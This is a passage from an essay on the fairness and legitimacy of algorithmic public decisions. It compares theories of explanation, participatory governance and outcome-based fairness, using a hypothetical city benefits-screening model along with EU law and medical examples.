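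These remedies suit systems like CBMS particularly well because the law determines the right answer, and a tester can check whether the software reaches it. The city's model, however, learned from past cases, and no law specifies how much four address changes should add to a score. Testers could find applicants whom the model wrongly flags, but they would have no written rule to compare its scoring with. Publishing the code would also reveal less, since much of how the model scores people depends on numbers it learned from the data.

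### Why institutions owe people reasons

People who agree on these safeguards can disagree about their purpose, and this affects what counts as a good explanation. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) compares what several theories would require when judges use AI. The theories differ most over plausible but unfaithful explanations, which don't match what the software did. For example, the city's letter might attribute the decision to the applicant's income when most of her score came from address changes.

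One reason to explain a decision is to prevent errors. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, argues that legal procedures should minimize the sum of the harm from wrong decisions and the expense of the procedures. On this theory, the misleading letter is nearly worthless, because the applicant would dispute her income while the real cause went unexamined. But she has no right to a better letter if writing one costs more than it saves. Metikoš and Van Domselaar point out that this theory could justify an opaque system that makes mistakes if the savings were large enough.

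The philosopher Ronald Dworkin also valued procedures for their results but rejected this kind of trade. He thought a person whom the law favours is entitled to win even if society loses by it, so a wrong decision does her a moral harm that savings elsewhere can't cancel. He still thought that people have no general right to the most accurate procedure possible, and that a democracy may decide how much to spend on avoiding such harm as long as the risk falls equally on everyone. The city's process may fail that condition even though its false positive rate is 10% in both groups, because applicants with unstable housing could face a much higher risk than others in the same group.

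Other philosophers base the right to reasons on dignity. Jeremy Waldron argues that a court should treat someone in a legal procedure as a responsible person to inform and consult, not as a thing to make decisions about. The court therefore owes her a hearing even if it would have decided correctly without one. This plausibly explains why it is wrong to stop someone's benefits without telling her why or hearing from her, even if she turns out to be ineligible.

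But the dignity view may be too permissive about unfaithful explanations. Metikoš and Van Domselaar discuss an argument by Zerilli and others that it would be a double standard to expect more of software than of judges. We don't demand to know what went on in a judge's brain. Her upbringing or mood may have influenced her, but the parties debate the reasons she gives. But a judge's stated reasons also constrain her. A higher court can overturn her decision if it rejects them, and she is expected to apply them in the next case. An approximate explanation of a model doesn't constrain the model. Even if the applicant proved that the letter was wrong about her income, her score might hardly change.

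### Relations of respect

Meyerson and Mackenzie (2018), in *Procedural justice and the law*, develop a relational account that draws on social psychology. People's sense of their own worth depends partly on how others treat them, and how officials treat someone signals whether she counts as an equal member of the community. Metikoš and Van Domselaar summarize the account's requirements as impartiality, trustworthiness, respect and voice. The account gives more weight than the dignity view to what real people can manage, so an explanation that only a confident, well-educated applicant could follow would be inadequate for many of the people it is meant to help.

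The psychological findings can't establish the theory on their own, because people can accept an unjust process. Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott acknowledge this, and their book *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory* is meant to supply the moral theory that the experiments lack.

A more serious difficulty is that Meyerson and Mackenzie count attentive listening by officials as voice "even when there is no chance of influencing the outcome". This makes sense in some cases, such as a victim's statement after a sentence has become final. But if the city's applicants learned that no hearing had ever lifted a flag, most would probably feel mocked. Meyerson and Mackenzie also hold that trustworthiness need not involve honesty, only that people feel the authorities care about them and want to be fair. Metikoš and Van Domselaar infer that the account would allow an unfaithful explanation,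 and worry that a friendly but false letter could leave an applicant feeling respected while the injustice continued.

Metikoš and Van Domselaar still prefer the relational account, but add that people must have an effective chance to correct mistakes. Explanations should therefore be faithful and specific to the case, even if this sometimes requires a simpler and less accurate model, and courts should help people who lack the means to contest a decision. Metikoš and Van Domselaar take this requirement from the theories about preventing errors, but a relational theorist could also defend it directly, on the grounds that giving someone a false reason to keep her content doesn't treat her as an equal. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, interpret the relational approach in a way that supports this. They argue that the procedure must be respectful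 and the outcome must also be compatible with good relations between people, and that an official who gives people a say must be willing to consider their needs.

### Scarce organs and predictable people

In medicine, the philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium without understanding how the drugs worked, because the evidence showed that they worked. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" Accuracy?*, reply that his argument overlooks decisions about who gets scarce resources, such as a liver for transplant. They agree that accuracy matters because it helps doctors save more lives with the livers available. But they argue that fair allocation also requires accountability, transparency and the avoidance of bias, and that an algorithm nobody can explain threatens all three.

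It makes sense to distinguish choosing a treatment from allocating a scarce organ. A patient who takes lithium mainly wants to know whether it will help her. But when a liver goes to someone else, the patient who doesn't get it may have had an equally strong claim, so she can reasonably ask why the other patient came first.

Answering her may not require an explainable algorithm. A hospital could tell her that it gives priority to the patients most likely to survive, show how well it has tested the predictions, and let her correct her medical record. This would give her reasons for the decision without explaining how the model calculated her chances. If she suspected that the model underestimated survival for people like her, she would also need evidence about its predictions for them. The argument therefore makes a strong case for justifying the allocation and checking for bias, and a weaker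 one for requiring every model to be understandable. Rueda and colleagues also note that some medical systems have been both accurate and explainable, so hospitals may not always have to choose between the two.

The philosopher Aaron Schultz (2026) raises a more radical objection to algorithmic decisions in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*. He starts from Rawls's idea that citizens are free partly because they are "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", meaning that their claims on others carry weight simply because they make them. Justice requires treating people as free in this sense. Schultz argues that algorithms can't regard anyone as free because they don't think, and that treating someone as predictable is incompatible with treating her as free. If a court denies bail because software gives a defendant a 75% chance of fleeing, Schultz sees nothing in that calculation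 that respects the defendant's freedom.

This argument would probably also rule out practices that are acceptable. Judges predicted whether defendants would flee long before they had software, and a friend who correctly predicts that you will be late doesn't deny your freedom. Officials can also treat people fairly while using statutes and forms, which don't think either. The argument applies less clearly to the city's model, which estimates whether someone is eligible now, not what she will choose to do later.

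Schultz is more persuasive about what happens after the prediction. He allows that a decision might still be fair if a person can give reasons for it that don't depend on the software. If the official's only reason is the score, the official's presence is "merely performative". The applicant who lost her job needs an official who would change their mind on seeing the dismissal letter. With such an official, the city can predict and still treat the applicant as someone whose claims count.

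### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract with someone.

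In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how a company must explain an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the scoring company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

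CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, notes that the Court linked this right to the right under Article 22 to express a view on an automated decision and challenge it. The words "actually applied" also seem hard to reconcile with an explanation that is merely plausible. If the city were in the EU, a letter that gave the applicant's income as the reason for a score caused by address changes would probably not comply.

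Whether the GDPR covers the city's screening depends on who makes the decision. If the city automatically investigates everyone who scores above 0.6, the flag looks like a decision made by software alone, and weeks without payment could well be a significant effect. If an official genuinely considers each case first, Article 22 may not apply. Metikoš and Van Domselaar think the same limit makes the GDPR poorly suited to courts, where most AI assists judges rather than replacing them.

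The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some of these cases. Article 86 lets a person obtain "meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right extends to systems that help judges research and interpret facts or law. Metikoš and Van Domselaar wrote in December 2025 that the act gave individuals only one other procedural right, the right to lodge a complaint. An applicant who relied on the act alone could therefore learn why the city flagged her but still not get a hearing. They also note that neither law states why people should be able to contest decisions, so courts are left to choose among the theories when they decide how good an explanation must be.

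### False reassurance, unequal appeals and bad reviewers

An institution can give reasons for show. Metikoš and Van Domselaar warn that explanations may become "procedural sedatives", which make a process feel fair while its injustices continue. Outsiders can look for signs of this if the city publishes how many hearings it holds and how many flags it lifts as a result. If it never lifts any, either its model is extremely accurate or its hearings don't give people a real chance to change the outcome.

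A right to appeal also favours people with time, money and confidence. Edwards and Veale use the term "transparency fallacy" for the expectation that ordinary people can find the faults in a complex system once they have an explanation. The problem is worse in welfare cases, where people who have to contest an error are often poor.

If one group appeals more often than another, the final decisions can fail a fairness measure that the model satisfies. The city wrongly flags 6 of the 60 eligible applicants in group A and 8 of the 80 in group B, or 10% of each. Suppose a third of the wrongly flagged applicants in group A appeal, three-quarters of those in group B do, and every appeal succeeds. Four people remain wrongly flagged in group A and two in group B, so the rates are now 6.7% and 2.5%, even though the model hasn't changed.

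Legal help would reduce this gap, but the city could also look for mistakes without waiting for people to complain. Citron proposes that an agency's own quality control partly replace procedures that rely on individuals to argue their case. For example, the city could check a random sample of flags from both groups, including flags nobody has appealed, and correct the cause of any error for everyone.

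Human review can add mistakes. Of the city's 59 flags, 45 are correct and 14 are wrong. If an official reviewed all of them and was right 70% of the time, whether or not the flag was correct, she would make about 18 mistakes, more than the 14 she was supposed to fix. She would have to be right more than 76% of the time (45 of 59) to reduce the number of mistakes.

That calculation understates the value of reviewers in some ways. It treats all mistakes as equally bad, although stopping an eligible family's payments may do much more harm than missing an ineligible claim. Eligible people also have more reason to appeal, so a reviewer who handles only appeals should see a larger share of wrong flags. Most importantly, a reviewer can consider evidence that the model never had. An official who guesses again from the same file may well do worse than the software, but one who also has the applicant's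 dismissal letter should do much better.

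## The view that affected people should help build the system

At a hearing, an applicant may persuade an official to remove one wrong flag, but she usually can't change the model, the threshold of 0.6 or the decision to score applicants at all. Some writers therefore argue that the process is fair only if the people it affects helped choose the system's aims, data, fairness measure and limits.

Supporters of this view often call for "democratizing AI", a phrase that can also mean making AI products more widely available. Wielinga and Buijsman use it to mean giving affected people influence over whether and how an institution builds and uses a system. They complain that most writers explain how to do this but say little about why. The literature contains at least three reasons, and they don't all support the same kind of participation.

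### Disagreement about what is fair

In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong objects to treating fairness as a technical problem. That approach requires an agreed definition of fairness to build into the software, and there isn't one. By 2018 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had counted 21 definitions.

Some popular definitions of fairness also conflict. The city's system flags 10% of eligible applicants in both groups, and eligible applicants will care about that rate. An investigator may care more about the share of flags that are correct, which is 83% in group A (30 of 36) but only 65% in group B (15 of 23). Because group A contains more ineligible people, the city could make these shares equal only by letting the error rates differ, unless its model never flagged an eligible person. Wong concludes that choosing a measure means choosing between people's interests, which makes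 it a political decision. He adds a principle from democratic theory, that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them.

Since reasonable people will go on disagreeing, Wong looks for a fair way to decide, and he finds one in health care. Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed "accountability for reasonableness" for health plans and public authorities that can't pay for every treatment. They thought that no principle precise enough to rank the competing claims had general support. So they asked which process most people could accept as fair, and let that process determine what counts as a fair result, much as in pure procedural justice. Wong adapts their four conditions to algorithms. For the city, they would mean roughly this:

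- Publicity: the city publishes the fairness measure it chose and its reasons. Wong adds that it must explain in plain language who stands to gain and lose.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant if they wanted terms they could justify to one another. An obvious test is to include a broad range of affected people in the discussion.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge the choice, and the city reconsiders it when new evidence or arguments appear.
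- Regulation: a public body makes sure that the city meets the other three conditions.

Critics have pointed out that Daniels and Sabin never define "fair-minded". Wong is drawn to a replacement from the political theorist Gabriele Badano, under which decision-makers must look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. Every choice creates losers, so in practice this means picking the option that is most acceptable to the people who like it least. Suppose a lower threshold would save each taxpayer a few cents a year and leave twenty more eligible families without money for weeks. Under Badano's rule, decision-makers would compare one family's complaint with one taxpayer's, however many taxpayers there are, and reject the lower threshold because the family's complaint is stronger.

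This framework requires good reasons more clearly than it requires participation. A conscientious agency could meet the conditions on publicity, appeals and regulation without including any outsider in its deliberations. Even under the relevance condition, affected people can test the agency's reasons but have no right to decide. Wong admits that an emphasis on rational argument could exclude people who express themselves in other ways, and suggests exploring whether personal stories could be included.

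### What affected people know

People affected by a system can often tell its developers what the data mean. Suppose the city's housing office keeps moving homeless families between temporary flats. A developer sees only that address changes predict ineligibility, but a claimant knows that the city caused many of those moves.

Murphy and Taylor (2023), in *To democratize or not to democratize AI?*, argue that local knowledge of this kind makes AI more effective and less harmful. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) consider participation essential for understanding what historically marginalized communities need. According to Data & Society's *Democratizing AI*, public input can improve a programme or lead to the rejection of proposals that a community doesn't support.

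Wielinga and Buijsman point out that if better results are the only reason for participation, there is no reason for it once something else produces the same results. The city could learn about the housing office from a few interviews, or by hiring a former caseworker. So affected people's knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but a weaker reason to give them a vote.

### Power that runs only one way

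Wielinga and Buijsman want a reason for involving affected people that would hold even if participation improved nothing, and they take it from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Young thought a just society lets people develop and express themselves, and take part in determining their actions and the conditions in which they act. In her view, people live under domination when others can determine those conditions "without reciprocation".

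Wielinga and Buijsman apply this to systems that check benefit claims, rank job applicants or score borrowers. These systems shape what people can do, but those people usually have no comparable influence over whoever builds or runs the systems. Wielinga and Buijsman call this domination unless the people affected gain some democratic control. According to a study they cite, civil servants in Dutch municipalities often develop such systems on their own authority, so residents haven't taken part even through their elected politicians. If an elected government had ordered the system, Wielinga and Buijsman would no longer call it domination, but would still call it oppressive towards any group whose views the government had ignored.

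Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, take a stricter view. They follow philosophers such as Philip Pettit, who define domination as subjection to someone else's arbitrary will. The subjects of a kind dictator still live under domination because nothing guarantees that he will stay kind. A developer who can choose whom to invite and which suggestions to use has the same sort of power on a smaller scale, even if the workshops go well. On this account, people need a legal right to take part, not just an invitation.

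Wielinga and Buijsman admit that it is an open question how much influence over someone's life amounts to domination, and they assume that less than total control is enough. But a supermarket that changes its opening hours also shapes its customers' days, and few people think that customers should therefore govern it. The argument is much stronger for a benefits office, because applicants can't take their claims elsewhere. Even there, a claimant with one vote among 10,000 can't determine the conditions in which she acts, although claimants as a group might.

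### From consultation to a veto

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a ladder. As Maas and Moreno Inglés summarize it, officials at the bottom educate or manipulate people into supporting a decision. On the middle rungs, which Arnstein considered tokenism, people give opinions that carry little weight. At the top, they share the decision or control it. For the city's screening, the main options might look like this:

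| Procedure | Who takes part | What they may decide | Can they stop the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | People the city invites, or anyone who replies | Nothing; they comment on the city's plan | No |
| Citizens' jury | Residents chosen by lot to match the population | Recommendations on a question the organizers set | No, but they can advise against it if the question allows |
| Vote on rules | A sample of residents, or all of them | Yes or no to each feature or rule | Only if that is on the ballot |
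| Standing council | Elected members, members chosen by lot, or delegates of claimants' groups | Changes to features, measures and limits while the system is in use | Only if the law gives it that power |
| Veto | Representatives of affected groups | Whether the project goes ahead | Yes |

Consultation takes the fewest resources of these forms of participation and is the easiest to ignore. Under the recitals of the EU's AI Act, providers should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant". Maas and Moreno Inglés object that this leaves the choice largely to the companies.

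A citizens' jury gives people time to learn before they judge. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a jury in Brussels that considered an imaginary AI system for rationing electricity during shortages. The organizers recruited 100 volunteers online and in the street, then used a lottery to choose 20 who matched the population. They paid the jurors for three eight-hour weekend sessions. The jurors spent about a third of the process learning from a computer scientist, a legal scholar and an information pack. They then ranked households and values, and produced seven guiding principles, such as guaranteeing everyone's primary needs.

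The jurors had no opportunity to reject the system. The researchers, whose project was about AI, had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether to use it at all, and one juror complained about this afterwards. Pop Stefanija and Heyman openly acknowledge this problem, which is serious for anyone citing such a jury as evidence of public support, because the jurors never got to say whether they supported the system.

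Voting can reach many more people. The feature surveys of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues come close to a vote, but Wong objects that adding up preferences involves no exchange of reasons. Voters don't have to explain their choices, and they learn nothing from the people the system harms. Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, raise a similar objection to choosing a fairness measure for COMPAS by majority vote. They suggest that people with competing interests could write a policy proposal together, and that researchers could test whether the discussion changed anyone's views. They don't insist on agreement, and mainly hope each side will learn why the other cares about, say, false positives. That understanding would be useful, but a court still needs a measure even if the group can't agree on one.

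The city may retrain its model every few months, long after a jury or vote has ended. A standing council could review each change, which would help meet Wong's condition on revision. Maas and Moreno Inglés make a related proposal, that the law require every design process to include an independent person or body. This person or body would suggest whom to invite and check what the developers did with people's input, and participants could contest the result.

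Few procedures let people refuse a system altogether. The one Curto and Comim (2023) describe in *SAF* allows this at the start. Before development begins, stakeholders agree on what the system is for, and if they conclude that nobody needs it, the developers should not build it. But the development team chooses the stakeholders, after making its own assessment of the likely impact. Curto and Comim say that stakeholders must "feel empowered" to conclude that the system isn't needed, which is weaker than having the legal power to enforce that conclusion.

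### Whose views should carry the most weight

Giving a say to everyone the screening affects would include claimants, their children and landlords, taxpayers, and people who may need benefits in ten years. A narrower principle in democratic theory includes only people whom an institution can compel to follow its decisions. That would favour claimants, who must cooperate with an investigation or lose their benefits, over taxpayers, who only pay for it.

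If one resident in twenty claims benefits, a jury of 20 chosen purely by lot has a 36% chance of including no claimants (0.95²⁰). The organizers could reserve seats for claimants, in line with Young's view that oppressed groups need systematic representation, but they would then have to decide how to fill those seats. Wielinga and Buijsman note that the people concerned may be more willing to accept representatives they elected, while representatives chosen by lot may resemble them more, but don't say which method is better.

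Even with reserved seats, four claimants on a jury of 20 could lose every vote about a system that investigates only claimants. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore think that majority voting is unlikely to be enough, and that decision-makers must give the minority's needs proper weight. It is hard to check whether they have, because the vote count would be the same whether the claimants lost through prejudice or because the others had better arguments. Wielinga and Buijsman recommend recording what participants asked for, which would at least show whether they got any of it.

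Giving claimants the final say has the opposite problem. They might refuse every check, even though taxpayers and other claimants who depend on the same budget also have a legitimate interest. Curto and Comim want special attention for vulnerable groups but would include everyone else with a legitimate stake. Badano's rule seems a better guide than a simple majority or an unlimited veto. It would prevent an eligible family from being left without money for weeks to achieve a trivial saving, but it wouldn't let someone block a check merely because he finds it annoying. Somebody would still have to judge how strong each complaint is, and people could disagree about that too.

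### The case against participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, raises five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

He thinks the demand for participation has weak grounds. As Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct his argument, participation takes a lot of time and money and can lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification, such as coercion or a pervasive effect on people's lives. AI doesn't provide that justification, because the power to coerce belongs to the institution that uses it. The benefits office, for example, could already stop people's payments before it bought any software.

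Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people in a broader sense, since they can no longer opt out of it. That sense seems too broad, because people can't really opt out of electricity either. Wielinga and Buijsman argue more convincingly that systems for checking benefit claims are coercive and therefore need democratic control by Himmelreich's own criteria. He could agree, and add that the benefits office needs this control with or without the software. They would then disagree only about whether new software is a good occasion to demand it.

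Himmelreich also considers participation redundant because voters already elect people to make laws and supervise agencies. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that laws leave important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on generative AI output doesn't mean voters have agreed to let companies replace their translators with AI. Similarly, a city council that approves a budget for fraud detection hasn't chosen a threshold of 0.6. This is a good answer for most cities as they are now, but it would be less convincing if they followed Himmelreich's advice and, for example, the council debated the threshold in public after hearing from claimants.

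His objection about resources is harder to dismiss. The people with the most at stake often have the least time, money and freedom to organize, so participation can favour everyone else. Organizers can pay people and choose convenient times. The Brussels jury's organizers did both, but only 14 of the 20 selected jurors came to the first session, 12 to the second and 9 to the last. All 20 had volunteered, and the reasons they gave included an existing interest in AI or civic life.

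Two objections remain. The first is that participation is "morally myopic", creating oversights and moral problems of its own. The second is that it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it, such as discriminatory hiring. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that giving oppressed groups effective representation in the process would probably help with those injustices. This is plausible, but they give no evidence for it, and a majority can still vote for a discriminatory rule. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight common arguments against democratization are misconceptions, though they accept that it may have drawbacks.

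Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, also warn of "participation-washing", in which public involvement makes a project look more legitimate than it is. For example, the city could hold three workshops, reword a letter as a result, and cite the workshops whenever anyone objected to the threshold.

One reply to Sloane and colleagues is that their objection is to weak participation, and is a reason to give people more power. Maas and Moreno Inglés take this view. They want developers to disclose what participants said and what they did in response, and they think power will stay with a few large companies unless more of the technology is collectively owned. But giving people more power probably requires more resources, since people need longer to understand a system they will control than one they will only comment on. This reply therefore makes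 Himmelreich's objection about resources more pressing.

### Unpaid work

A claimant who explains to developers why some families move so often gives them information that a consultant would charge for. Wielinga and Buijsman call it epistemic exploitation when one group systematically uses another's knowledge and effort without giving anything back. They draw on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus to describe how this can happen. The owners of a system may get a smoother and more profitable launch while participants get little of what they wanted. An institution may keep asking groups it used to exclude to fill gaps in its knowledge, which Pohlhaus compares to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings are accessible. It may also ask about experiences that its standards of evidence prevent it from recognizing. For example, people of colour who describe subtle slights may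 have to prove that each one was not a misunderstanding.

Paying participants is the obvious remedy. Wielinga and Buijsman say that participation would then be "no more exploitative than other kinds of paid labor", which is a modest standard. Pay doesn't help people who are too ill to do the work. It also doesn't make participation fully voluntary, because someone may not feel free to refuse an invitation from the office that controls her benefits.

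Wielinga and Buijsman suggest that officials could do more themselves to get to know the people affected and how they live. They also prefer to involve people in governing a system rather than designing it, because governing takes less of people's labour and gives them more control. They think it is unfair for an institution to ask people to take part if it can't offer them any real influence.

Their theory also allows a fair procedure to outweigh a better outcome in some cases, which the people affected may not always want. An eligible applicant offered either a seat on the council or a model that wrongly flagged half as many people might well choose the model.

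## The view that outcomes come first

Some philosophers and computer scientists think we should treat a decision procedure as a tool, so that one procedure is better than another only if it produces better results. An applicant who would rather have a more accurate model than a seat on the council is treating the procedure this way.

Suppose the city can keep its present system, which wrongly flags 14 eligible applicants, or switch to a more open and consultative one that wrongly flags 20. Choosing the second system for its own sake would leave six more families without money for weeks. The outcome view already counts any other harm that openness prevents. If openness prevents none, it is hard to see what justifies the hardship to those six families.

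### Referrals to a specialist

The philosopher Sune Holm defends a version of this view for medical referrals. Wielinga and Buijsman call it "Procedural Instrumentalism". Holm's example is a device that checks photographs of a diabetic patient's retinas for signs of a disease that can cause blindness. It recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. Holm asks when patients should accept such a recommendation as legitimate, given that it may be wrong.

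He answers that the device's legitimacy depends on how accurate and fair its results are. Fairness here concerns who suffers the mistakes, so a very accurate device could still lack legitimacy if most of the missed cases fell in one group. The device's features, its threshold and whether anyone can explain its output matter only if they affect the results.

A clinic may need a different threshold for each group to spread mistakes evenly, so one patient might get a referral while another with the same score does not. Holm replies that specialists' time is scarce, and that at this stage the doctor's job is to distribute it well across all patients. That answer is reasonable for a screening programme but would be a poor one to give an eligible applicant whose payment has stopped, because she is entitled to the money under the benefit rules, however the city's mistakes are distributed. Holm excludes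 from his argument treatment choices that doctors and patients should make together.

### Putting a price on mistakes

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, turn a similar view into a method for designing decision rules. The designer assigns a value to each possible result and chooses the rule with the highest expected total value. The method is consequentialist because the designer judges a rule by its consequences.

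Suppose the city decides that missing an ineligible claim costs $1,000, and that a false alarm, which leaves an eligible family without money for weeks, does $1,500 of harm. It counts correct decisions as costing nothing. If an applicant has a probability *p* of being ineligible, investigating her has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $1,500, and leaving her alone has an expected cost of *p* × $1,000:

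| Chance that she is ineligible | Expected cost of investigating | Expected cost of leaving her alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $750 | $500 |
| 0.6 | $600 | $600 |
| 0.7 | $450 | $700 |

The costs are equal at 0.6, so the city should investigate everyone above that point. In general:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

An earlier version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), gives a fuller formula that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. The value of correctly leaving someone alone appears in both the numerator and the denominator, while the value of correctly catching someone appears only in the denominator. A city that valued catching ineligible claimants more would therefore have a lower threshold.

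The calculation works only if a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of being ineligible, and it assumes that a given mistake does the same harm in every case. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that the harm can vary from person to person, that an institution may not be able to afford the best action for everyone, and that one decision can affect other people. If a false alarm would do $3,000 of harm to a family with no savings, the best threshold for that family is 0.75. A consequentialist therefore has no objection in principle to using different thresholds for different people.

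### Judging gaps between groups by their effects

A single risk threshold usually leads to different decision rates in different groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate this with diabetes screening and US survey data on about 15,000 adults. If early treatment is worth 50 times as much as the test costs, the best policy is to test everyone with at least a 2% risk of diabetes. The researchers use a published recommendation of 1.5%, which would mean screening 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans.

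A clinic could achieve demographic parity, screening 75% of both groups, by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for White Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, and some White Americans would take one that wasn't worth the trouble.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, in settings like this one, the rule with the best total effects violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates for almost every set of risk distributions, so the city's equal rates of 10% would be an unusual coincidence.

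They take the same approach to leaving out race. In a related paper, *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimate that a model without race would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients even though they could expect to benefit, and would recommend unnecessary screening for about 9% of White patients. They point out that people can treat a ban on using race either as an end in itself or as a means to better results. On the second view, a clinic should drop the ban if it does more harm than good. Both papers concede that the ban may sometimes be worth its drawbacks, for example because race-based scores could encourage false beliefs about innate differences.

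The diabetes example suits this approach unusually well, because the patient who bears the burden of the test also gets the benefit. In the city's case, false alarms harm applicants, while the money saved goes to the public budget. Suppose the city flags 30 people in each group, as demographic parity requires. It drops six applicants in group A who each have a 65% chance of being ineligible, and adds seven in group B who each have a 50% chance. By the city's figures, expected costs rise by $2,500. But the change also spares about two eligible families in group A and harms three or four in group B. Because parity helps some people here instead of hurting everyone, the city needs an argument for adding up gains and losses that fall on different people.

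People also sometimes think it fair to ignore differences in risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, where everyone's bags go through the scanner even though some passengers pose more risk. Universal screening may avoid resentment and be harder to evade, as a consequentialist could reply, but these benefits probably aren't the main reason people find it fair.

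### Accuracy or explanation

If only results matter, an accurate model that nobody can explain is better than a less accurate one that somebody can, unless the explanation itself improves the results. Some people reject this in medicine, holding that clinicians must have access to an explanation of why a system produced its output. Holm calls this position the "Explanation View" in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*.

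Two citizens' juries in England considered the choice in 2019, as van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. Each jury had 18 members, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four scenarios. They then voted for one of three systems:

| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
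|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The kidney result is hard to reconcile with Rueda and colleagues' view that fair allocation of scarce organs requires an algorithm people can understand. One group of jurors compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you won. But a patient who doesn't get the kidney may see it differently.

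Some of the jurors' reasons fit the outcome view, although their votes on recruitment and criminal justice seem to count against it. They valued explanations partly because people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and because humans could find and correct bias. An instrumentalist can count both as benefits. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to write a better application, while a stroke patient has less use for an account of how the software read her scan.

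The juries were small, and the organizers chose the accuracy levels to offer clear choices rather than to match real systems. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, found a broadly similar priority across seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants wanted AI they could understand, especially when stakes were high or resources scarce, but put accuracy first. These findings cannot establish which system is legitimate, but they make it harder to claim that the public always wants an explanation.

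For the city, the answer depends on what applicants can do with an explanation. Its present model misses 15 ineligible claims and wrongly flags 14 eligible applicants, costing $36,000 in total. Suppose an explainable model would miss 18 and wrongly flag 20, costing $48,000. If eight of those 20 applicants used the explanation to get the flag lifted before their payments stopped, the two models would cost the same. If ten did, the less accurate model would be better. This assumes that corrections cost nothing and that people flagged by the present model have no effective appeal. The city would have to test these assumptions with real applicants.

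### Right decisions reached in the wrong way

Critics of the outcome view often point to correct decisions that still seem unfair. For example, an investigator might flag a woman because he thinks people with her accent cheat, and she might turn out to be ineligible. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a study by Martin and Waldman in which people rejected algorithmic decisions made on arbitrary or morally problematic grounds, whether the result was good or bad for the person.

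An instrumentalist can reply that the investigator's prejudice will lead him to flag many eligible people too. People may object to bad reasons because they expect such reasons to produce more mistakes overall. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that the study leaves this explanation open, because participants judged single decisions.

Luck is an easier problem for instrumentalists because they assess the procedure, not the single result. They need not approve of a city that flagged people by tossing a coin just because some of its flags were correct. Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, sets three demanding conditions for legal and political procedures: the procedure must be highly reliable, the result must not come from a predictable failure, and failures must fall fairly evenly across the population. The last condition matters because a system can be accurate overall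 and still be wrong about much of one group. If it is right about 95% of people, and all its mistakes fall on a group that makes up 10% of them, it is wrong about half of that group.

The hardest case for this view is a correct decision made without a hearing. Since 2015, the High Court in England and Wales has normally had to refuse a remedy for an unlawful official decision if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the fault. *Why Fair Procedures Always Make a Difference* gives the example of a council that approves a shopping centre without consulting local residents. If the judge thinks it highly likely that the council would have approved it anyway, the residents are normally refused a remedy. According to the article, the best defence of the rule is that fair procedures exist only to produce correct outcomes, so nothing of value is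 lost when a flaw leaves a correct outcome unchanged.

Even an instrumentalist has reason to dislike this rule. The courts previously refused a remedy only if the same result was inevitable. If "highly likely" means a 90% chance, about one in ten people refused a remedy would have had a different result. The judge also has to guess what the residents would have said, and the council's failure to ask them makes that guess less reliable.

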